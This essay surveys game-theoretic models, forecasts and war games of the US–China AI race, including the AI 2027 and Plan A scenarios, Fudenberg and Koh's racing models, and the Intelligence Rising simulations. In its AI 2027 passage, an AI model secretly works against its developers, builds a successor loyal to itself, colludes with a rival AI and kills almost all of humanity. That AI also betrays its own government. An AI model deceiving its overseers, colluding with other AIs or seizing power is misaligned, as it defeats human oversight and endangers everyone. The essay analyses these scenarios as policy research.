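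The two governments are therefore in different games. Washington is in deadlock because it expects to win and prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. Beijing prefers mutual restraint but won't slow down alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the state that is ahead is usually the first to pause because it needs extra speed least. Washington's choice to race makes sense only if it sees little danger or thinks its lead is too small to risk.

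In September 2027, researchers at the American company OpenBrain find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human, is secretly working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the scenario splits in two at that decision.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the government's trust. Both countries build up huge arsenals under their AIs' direction. In 2029 they make peace by replacing both AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone. But the two AIs have made their own bargain, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost all of humanity.

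In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two changed votes separate the endings. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. To protect its lead, the US government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of five American competitors, which raises the company's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, but DeepCent has still caught up by December. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if Washington refuses. Neither government wants to look weak or fully trusts the available inspection methods, so they agree on nothing and race again. They avoid war because in July 2028 China's AI secretly betrays its government to the United States. The AIs arrange a treaty, and by 2030 the Chinese government has fallen and the United States dominates a world government.

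The two governments don't negotiate a lasting deal by themselves in either ending. The treaties hold because both countries install chips that can run only the AI that enforces the treaty. They replace the chips in stages, so that neither side can gain by backing out halfway. This is an ingenious solution to the commitment problem, since a country that grows stronger later can't easily break a treaty enforced by its own computers. But the governments have to trust the AIs that design the system, and at least one government is wrong to trust them in each ending.

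*AI 2027* also gives little reason to hope that threats of sabotage will restrain a race. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent by 25%, and later by 40%, but China doesn't give up.

### Plan A and the problem of keeping a deal alive

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence permanently, but it thinks they can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

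The Plan A scenario begins with a race much like the one in *AI 2027*. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, several frightening demonstrations of what AI can do then convince the US government that events are getting out of control. The president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts because it shares some of these fears and is losing the race, so it would prefer an enforced tie.

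To find the chips, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new ones and trace the old ones through sales records, which Alexander says would locate about 98.5% of them. The chips go into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies must publish their training methods but not their finished models. After a pause, the countries jointly raise the permitted level of AI capability, then stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems spend several years helping to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

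Publishing the research weakens the motive to race, because competitors can quickly copy any advance. But it also helps cheaters. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, estimates that a secret project could use about 38% of all the progress made under full transparency, compared with 7% if inspectors kept the methods secret. Companies would also have less reason to fund safety research, so governments would have to subsidise it.

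A longer-lasting deal is also dangerous because both countries keep adding computing power. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much. Plan A therefore puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them, leaving both with smaller agreed reserves roughly in proportion to their strength before the deal.

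Suppose the deal makes each country richer, adding 3 to R in the original prisoner's dilemma, where T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If a country could break the deal and keep those gains, T would rise to 7, and it would still do better by cheating. If the gains disappear when the deal does, T stays at 4 while R rises to 6, and the countries are in an assurance game. Because each year of growth gives them more to lose, the deal is weakest at the start, when they have nothing extra to lose and it depends on inspections.

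*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives countries no proper way to settle disputes before they resort to the destruct switch. A government might refuse to sign if one failed negotiation could wipe out a growing share of its economy. The objection is serious because the arrangement that discourages cheating also turns every major dispute into a game of chicken, in which the side that seems more willing to lose its data centres can demand concessions.

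The co-author's post cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and puts the risk from a secret project at around 20%. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, it would be about 7%, and a deal would have a 71% chance of lasting five years but only a 3% chance of lasting fifty. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the planners prefer to keep developing AI under supervision mainly because they think even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade.

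The co-author gives a 95% chance of a great future if the world follows Plan A well for ten years, and 20% with no slowdown. The first figure assumes the deal survives. If the deal has an even chance of collapsing, and a collapse leaves the world no better off than if nobody had tried, the chance of a great future when the deal is signed is about 58%. A collapse could also leave the world worse off if the data centres survived.

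Inspections can protect the deal only while superintelligence needs a lot of hardware. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter proposed keeping research secret and letting the two governments monitor each other's laboratories. Another asked what would happen if that research produced a method that needed very little computing power. Both governments would know the method, and each could use it secretly. They would then hold back only if each feared the technology enough to prefer restraint whatever the other did.

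### Shorter scenarios and a comparison

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection of essays that make claims about which stage is most dangerous, though they don't plot events month by month. Sarah Kreps puts the danger in the long uncertain period before AGI. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects the danger to grow as development speeds up, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and doing so is more dangerous when systems are more capable. Like Mueller, he also fears a first strike by a state that expects to lose its deterrent. If competitors in a fast race have less reason to be open, as Brundage's argument suggests, Kreps's advice to move faster and more openly could backfire.

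Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the collection why the usual kind of arms control would work poorly for AI. Military and civilian AI often look the same, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. Plan A deals with the same obstacle by making the research public, so inspectors have less to steal. The cartel would require much less of governments, but it wouldn't stop a civilian project from building a dangerous superintelligence.

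Karl Mueller's essay describes three ways to stop a rival from attacking an AI project: make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer enough benefits that the rival prefers peace. He notes that retaliation is the hardest to rely on because the victim of a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination may not be able to prove who did it.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts and combined different assumptions to produce *Advanced AI*, a European set of five scenarios that doesn't commit to any one path. The scenarios range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. If progress stalls, the players never reach a last round, and the repeated games described in the previous section continue.

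The United States and China are the main players in every row below except the European one, which covers several possible worlds.

| Scenario | Early | Midway | Near decisive capability | What switches the game | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | American companies race and China hesitates | Both countries race, with theft and sabotage | Deadlock for the United States; China wants a deal | China commits to racing; a US committee votes to carry on | AIs make their own bargain and kill almost everyone |
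| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | The same | The United States slows briefly, then both race under threat of war | The committee votes to slow down | AIs arrange a treaty that brings down China's government |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Race with the United States ahead | Assurance game with inspections | Joint pause at expert-level AI | Frightening AI capabilities convince Washington | Superintelligence in 2040, under a deal |
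| Kreps's essay | Uncertain race | Growing risk of misjudgement | More stable, as capabilities become clear | The arrival of AGI | Open |
| Brundage's essay | Race with cut corners | Errors become more costly | Temptation to strike first | Faster progress and fear of losing deterrence | Disaster, unless players agree on standards and checks |
| *Advanced AI* | Depends on the future | Depends on the future | Ranges from no such level to an intelligence explosion | How far and how fast AI improves | Five different endings |
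| *Situational Awareness* | Companies race | A US government project races China | Prisoner's dilemma, with fear of a secret breakout | Governments take superintelligence seriously | The United States wins and offers China terms |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues | Race | Each side prepares to sabotage the other | Chicken | One side makes a visible bid for dominance | A standoff that lasts until something better replaces it |

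### What the endings depend on

The two major scenarios, *AI 2027* and Plan A, both assume that China will want a deal if it is behind. In *AI 2027*, China proposes one, but the United States, which is ahead, refuses. In Plan A, the United States proposes the deal even though it is ahead, and China accepts. Alexander acknowledges that the United States is wise in Plan A "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they naturally would.

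Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. This is the strongest criticism of Plan A. The chip tracing and the data centres in Mongolia help only once Washington prefers mutual restraint to winning. The planners expect the leading American AI companies to oppose the deal strongly, but they don't show how a president would overcome that opposition.

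China's willingness is also less certain than it looks. According to Mazarr, many Chinese experts don't expect a decisive moment, and a government that thinks it can catch up has less reason to accept permanent inspections. Plan A also needs a large American lead, because an enforced tie would offer China much less if it had already caught up.

The size of the lead also matters in *AI 2027*, although the committee seems to underestimate how much time it gives OpenBrain. Its members fear that a pause would hand China the lead because DeepCent is only two months behind. But in August DeepCent was working at about half OpenBrain's pace, and at that rate it would need four months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two.

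The same lead matters more when progress is fast. When AI speeds up research 25-fold, two months of work equals about 50 months without AI, so each side has more to fear from being slightly behind. Fast progress also leaves less time to notice a danger and respond. In the default scenario that Plan A is meant to prevent, AI goes from the level of the best human experts to superintelligence in two months.

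In *AI 2027*, the committee in charge gets a warning only by luck, since Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4. The committee then has to act before it has proof. The proof comes in the slowdown ending, when researchers isolate copies of the model and the copies give contradictory answers. In the race ending, the company makes quick fixes that hide the symptoms. Only people who have already slowed down get the best evidence for restraint, so that evidence is hard to use as an argument for slowing down.

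The slowdown ending also depends on very quick technical success. The committee votes in October 2027, and by January 2028 OpenBrain has a highly capable model that really shares its makers' goals. Kokotajlo has since ridiculed that kind of timetable, asking in the interview produced by Rodriguez and Cox when in history anyone had solved such a problem in three months. He said it would probably take more than a year.

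Trust in inspections also changes the outcome. In *AI 2027*, engineers on both sides think by December 2027 that the inspection technology would work, but their governments aren't convinced. Plan A gives the technology one or two years to mature and allows for some cheating. Alexander reports an estimate that a project using the missing 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It would need less time if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI.

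### Dates, events and the cost of detail

By December 2026 the technical developments in *AI 2027* were roughly on schedule. Coding agents took over quickly in early 2026, as Alexander points out, though he helped write the scenario and is not a neutral judge. Research had also sped up about as much as expected. METR's November estimate implies that AI assistance made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. If half of progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, work on methods was going about 2.6 times as fast. In the scenario, that speedup is 2 for the last version of Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2 in January 2027.

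It is harder to match AI's scientific judgement to a stage in the scenario, where Agent-2 is as good as a lower-ranking OpenBrain scientist at choosing what to study. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to invent a training method, achieved only 15% of the gain from a recent method invented by humans. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

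Political events have gone differently. By mid-2026 in *AI 2027*, China has started to nationalise AI research and has built enough power capacity for the world's largest AI data centre. In reality, China still had several competing AI companies late that year. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The US and Chinese presidents were also discussing AI, whereas in the scenario China's diplomatic approaches fail. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. In the scenario, nobody votes on such a pause until October 2027.

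Like Aschenbrenner, the *AI 2027* team predicted the technology better than the reaction of governments, and that reaction decides which game the governments play.

The largest events in *AI 2027* have not happened yet, and its dates were always uncertain. According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI when they published it, but their median estimates were later. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automating AI research was the end of 2028.

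Even a good forecaster should expect a story this detailed to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all six happen is only about 26%. Putting a date on each step lowers it further. Extra detail can make a story easier to believe, but it always adds ways for the story to be wrong. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, while Friedman reports their range as 3% to 15%. If such a deal has an even chance of lasting ten years, the higher range implies a 2.5% to 10% chance that it both happens and lasts that long.

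Working through a plan in detail can expose problems that a short argument for "a slowdown" might miss. Plan A's first three principles are to buy time, publish research and spread AI widely. Kokotajlo says the fourth, making progress reversible, became necessary because the first three would leave the world with far more computing power if the deal failed.

Scenarios can also test a policy against several futures at once, as the Centre for Future Generations recommends. One example is equipment for monitoring data centres, which Rodriguez and Cox say would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new centre. Plan A can't work without this equipment, and in *AI 2027* better-tested equipment might have saved the talks of December 2027. It would also reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, and if AI progress stalled, little money would have been wasted. But in a close finish it could do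 harm by setting off the sprint that Tan warned of.

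## When restraint holds in models that run over time

Watching a rival helps a player only if it can still respond. In most of the models behind these forecasts, each player chooses once and can't change its choice. The repeated games allowed a response, but only in the next round, and every round began with the same payoffs. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia are closer to a real race, because capabilities build up over time and the players can react to each other along the way.

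### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. They wrote it in September, the month Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" and the heads of several other American AI companies voiced support.

In their model, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the level of AI that safety research and institutions can cope with, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate can rise as the leading firm gets further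 above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's progress. Restraint means both firms advance at speed g, level with the threshold.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which sums up how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that level. It has two cutoffs:

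lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

With a safety speed of 0.5, an α of 2 and a β of 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Nearest one-shot game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Deadlock |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or restraint | Assurance game |
| Above 1 | Only restraint | Harmony |

To see where the cutoffs come from, let one unit of time be ten years. Racing then adds 20% a year to a firm's profit, and the rival's racing takes away 10%. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points to their annual growth, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 5% a year.

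The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm whose rival is behind but will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it loses 10 points of growth a year but removes the danger until the rival catches up. Once the hazard is above 10% a year, slowing down is the better choice, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, whether restraint holds depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the follower will hold back once it has caught up, the leader does best to slow down and let it catch up. If the follower will race forever, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its starting profit, and racing is worth 0.3448. The leader then keeps racing because it gains 1.5% by doing so, and the ruinous race continues.

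None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a player is tempted by T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. Here the rival sees the breach immediately and races too, so a firm that starts racing gets roughly P, the payoff from a mutual race. Up to the upper cutoff, restraint can last if and only if both firms prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If safety advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because restrained firms can then go almost as fast as racing ones and have less to gain by breaking away. Racing also becomes less risky, because racers don't get as far ahead of the safety threshold, and this works against the fall in the cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first, provided the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply with distance past the threshold.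 But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to that distance, a race can sustain itself even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can.

### Starting late and cheating in secret

Restraint is harder for firms already above the threshold, because their existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up. During a pause, they bear the risk without the growth. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is 7.5% a year and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. If they are tied and above the threshold by less than about a year of racing, they will pause for up to two years and then advance only as fast as safety does. If they are further above it, they prefer to race until disaster strikes, although they would have chosen restraint had they started at the threshold. A late agreement may therefore require a longer pause than the firms will accept.

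Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide what they are doing. In another version of the model, firms see each other's AI models only on release, after a fixed detection lag. An AI model brings in profit and creates danger only once it is released. A firm that cheats can race in secret for the whole lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, both advance at the same speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead for as long as both survive.

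The longest lag that restraint can survive depends heavily on the danger. With the same numbers as before:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest detection lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | No lag is short enough |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2 years |
| 7.5% | 6 years |
| 9% | 14 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

The example allows such long lags because everything in it happens slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks. Inspectors who are quick enough today could be too slow once AI speeds up its own development, unless the danger grows faster than the gains from racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that AI companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research.

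### Why two firms that see each other stop

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh (July 2026), stopping is permanent. The danger in this model comes only from pushing the technology further, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning from what they have built.

If one of two rival firms has already stopped development, the other can raise its profit by some percentage by continuing for another year, but it risks losing everything. Once that risk exceeds the percentage gain, it stops too. If both firms are still racing when the risk reaches that level, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop as well. Neither can do better by continuing, so both stop by then. This result doesn't depend on a treaty or threat of punishment, and it extends to more than two firms.

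The firms stop when it suits them, which may be very late for everyone else. Suppose a firm's own progress adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away 10%, and the hazard of disaster starts at 1% a year and rises by about 65% each year. The firms stop after about six years, when the hazard has reached 20% a year and the cumulative chance of disaster is 32%. If they could commit to a joint stopping date, they would stop after about 4.6 years, when the cumulative chance is 16%. Competition therefore doubles the risk in this example, even though visibility ends the race.

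If stopping were reversible, firms could threaten to start again. Fudenberg and Koh note that such threats could support the earlier stopping date. The threats could also keep a race going for longer.

The result changes again if the danger remains after both firms stop, for example because dangerous systems are already in use. Whether they stop then depends on how much danger another year of development would add relative to the existing danger. Suppose they discount the future by 5% a year and another year of development would add 5 percentage points to the permanent hazard. They stop if the existing hazard is 10% but continue if it is 30%. A higher existing hazard makes the race longer because the firms have less of a future left to protect.

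### Delayed news and distrust

When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. In the example that Fudenberg and Koh use most, racing raises a firm's profit by 50% a year, and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit is 7 years. If news arrives faster than that, the firms stop, but each would like the other to go first, so they stop too late, though by less when the delay is shorter.

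Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a government that considered the danger imaginary would behave in the same way. With an average delay of two years and a hazard rate of 1, there are three levels of trust:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
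| About 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Each would stop first if it thought the other was likely to hold out |

Even at the highest level, two rational firms might never stop. At 30% trust, the chance that they never stop is at most 24%. The levels are this low only because the example is so dangerous.

More transparency can make restraint harder before it makes it easier. Take two firms that each see an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average, they can agree to stop together on a set date, because a firm that kept racing to check on its rival would run a huge risk for a long time. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, that period of risk is shorter, so each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and neither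 stops. Below about seven months, restraint becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that relied on a common date. This can happen only when firms doubt that their rivals would ever stop.

Knowing a rival's capabilities has a different effect from knowing whether it has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities could make disaster more likely, but they assumed that the best-performing team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model. The same lead might give a state a 62% chance of winning in one race and a 99% chance in another, depending on how "decisive" small advantages are.

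States that learn they are close in capability cut safety to get ahead, while those that learn they are far apart have less reason to. If small leads are decisive, the first effect is stronger, and it is safer for each state to know only its own capability. If luck plays a larger part, it is safer for all states to know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to be more decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which may well describe the next AI model. But the states in their model choose only once, so they can't use information to respond to each other's choices.

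### When the catastrophe still cancels out

In Tan's model, the catastrophe cost didn't affect the choice between waiting and deploying, because a player that waited suffered the same disaster as one that deployed. The same thing can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's models. If two firms are level and one will race whatever the other does, the other would lose profit by slowing down without reducing the danger, so it races however high the hazard is. When development is hidden, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms racing is an equilibrium at every level of danger.

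The cancellation therefore holds only if the rival would keep going after seeing the other player stop, or can't see it stop. Tan's justification for his assumption, that the race is already under way, isn't enough, because the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are also already racing, and they stop. If the rival can see a player slow down and responds to it, slowing down changes the danger for both, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

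Even a little trust can restore restraint. If news arrives after two years on average and the hazard rate is 0.6, a race to disaster is unavoidable when trust is below about 38%. At a hazard rate of 1, that threshold drops to about 9%. Greater danger makes restraint easier here, as it did when Tan's players could wait. Tan's result is the special case in which trust is zero.

### Waiting to learn

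In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances whatever the players do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), each state learns about a new technology at its own rate. It passes through three levels of knowledge and can use the technology safely at the third. Before that, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's utility by e, the enmity between the states, which is less than 1.

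The most dangerous player in this model is often a frustrated laggard. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard deploys early because it expects to lose otherwise. The leader may then hurry too, partly to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster. If such a laggard catches up, it can be more careful. With less enmity or a weaker laggard, the laggard instead waits while it is behind, and the risk rises when it draws level. If China closes the gap with the United States, the race could therefore become safer or more dangerous, depending on how much each side fears the other's victory.

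Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity (0.3), both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt has less than a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait while one is behind and deploy only the weaker version once they are level. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make disaster more likely overall by ending this restraint.

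This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that faster safety progress favours restraint. The results differ because of who benefits from that progress. In their model, it lets restrained firms go faster, while in this draft, a safer version of the technology makes it more tempting to deploy now. Safety research is therefore more likely to help restraint if players get the benefit only by waiting.

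### Sharing technology with the laggard

A leader might also persuade a laggard to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a deal in which the laggard gives up research and the leader shares its older discoveries. Each time the leader learns something new, it passes on something less advanced, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

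Sometimes the leader and the laggard will cooperate only if the gap between them is the right size. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win, and a leader that is three ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself because it has little to fear. They make a deal only when the gap is two. Higher stakes can make a leader willing to share even when the laggard is further behind. If the loss from coming second were smaller in this example, there would be no gap at which both would cooperate.

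Paying the laggard in cash often works less well than sharing technology, because the gap widens every year. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Aschenbrenner's offer to China has the same commitment problem. Sharing technology avoids it by keeping the laggard strong enough to race again.

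The draft takes its title from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that would only stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, some of which could have built a bomb within a decade, refused to sign without something in return. The final treaty of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. But Stafford and Trager cite some studies that found countries were more likely to seek weapons after receiving civilian help. This is a serious worry for AI because the same model can often serve both peaceful and military purposes.

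Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes hold even if the leader can't check whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance when transformative AI is a long way off. A secret project is less attractive when it would take many years to succeed. As transformative AI gets closer, cheating becomes more tempting and inspections matter more.

### Two firms, a known hazard and no finish line

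All these results depend on simplifications, some of which favour restraint. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a second firm in the race adds none. This assumption pushes the race towards an assurance game, as in Conitzer's duplex. If a close second were almost as dangerous as the leader, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for its rival, which Fudenberg and Koh suspect could encourage the rival to continue for longer.

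Most of the results are for two players, but real races have more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, much as in Tan's suicide region. Each firm in the model decides only once, so the model can't show whether rivals who saw each other stop would escape the race. But when there are many firms, each has more rivals to watch and more reason to suspect that one of them will never stop.

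Fudenberg and Koh's players also know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagreed, a firm in the first example that estimated the effective hazard at 0.4 would race, even if its rival estimated it at 0.8 and was willing to hold back. Inspection would not fix this, because the firms can already see what each other is doing and their disagreement is about the danger.

Both papers are about firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A firm in their model loses only its future profits in a disaster. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to hold back. But a government can lose its independence to a rival, whereas a firm that falls behind in these models only earns less and can always respond. The models don't include a capability that ends the contest. If such a capability exists and a secret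 project could reach it before anyone noticed, its rival would respond too late.

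## How people behave in experiments and war games about AI races

The players in formal models know what each outcome is worth to them and never make mistakes. To find out what people do, some researchers have volunteers play simple games for money. Others ask officials, students or AI specialists to act out a crisis.

### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people played online in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid about 3p more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had moved furthest won £2, or £1 each if they tied.

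A player who won after choosing unsafe development risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen it, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if they had chosen it every time.

Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had wrongly predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles to measure their appetite for risk. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

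Even the drop from 64% to 56% may not be due to the difference in maximum risk. The 10% group played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other differences, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the maximum risk.

These choices look reckless at the 90% level, where two players who always chose unsafe development could expect about 14p each from a typical nine-round race, compared with £1.18 if both always played safe. But against a rival who always played safe, a player who made a single unsafe choice in nine rounds had a 90% chance of winning the whole prize and could expect about £1.99. The temptation to do this was nearly the same at every risk level, which may be why the groups behaved so similarly.

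The rival's last move seems to have mattered more than being behind. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development next when level with the rival and both have just played safe. In the researchers' fullest model, that chance rises to about 65% if the rival has just chosen unsafe development instead, and to about 57% if both have just played safe but the player is one step behind.

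The paper's title refers to the second effect, but the evidence for it is weak. It barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant in a version of the model that leaves out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those in the lead were more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed. In another analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect of the rival's last move shrinks by half and also narrowly misses significance.

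The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless. It can't show how people would respond to a shared catastrophe, because each player risked only their own winnings.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers developed at Oxford and Cambridge, includes both a prize and the risk of a shared disaster. Usually 8 to 12 players form teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policies and decides where to spend its research effort, and it can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then decides the outcome. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

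*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. It mostly describes frequency with words such as "most" and "few".

In most games, the two governments raced by way of their companies, for example by funding them. In a large minority, the governments raced directly, often after nationalising a company. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. After such an agreement, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

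In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues predict such attacks, but they also hope the threat of one will hold the leader back, which it didn't in these games. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some games did include a pause before anyone had built AGI, and those games often ended better.

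Theft changed the course of many games. A team that stole the leader's AI near the end could turn a comfortable lead into a close race, with little time left to negotiate. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it. A change of US president could end an agreement, especially when a Republican replaced a Democrat. However, the facilitators admit that even American players struggled to switch between playing the two parties' leaders.

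Military build-ups caused less instability than build-ups of hacking power. The facilitators suggest this is because armies grow in public, while hackers can prepare in secret. This explanation fits the formal results on hidden development.

The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires a promise that the losing side can keep its own government and values. They don't know how to solve the commitment problem this creates.

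All this comes from the recollections of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had a standard written record for only 17 of the 43 games. One purpose of the game is to warn players about catastrophic risks, and its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be. The rules also encourage racing by giving each team its own conditions for winning. Workshops end at a set time, so players near the end have no future relationship to protect, as in the last round of a repeated dilemma.

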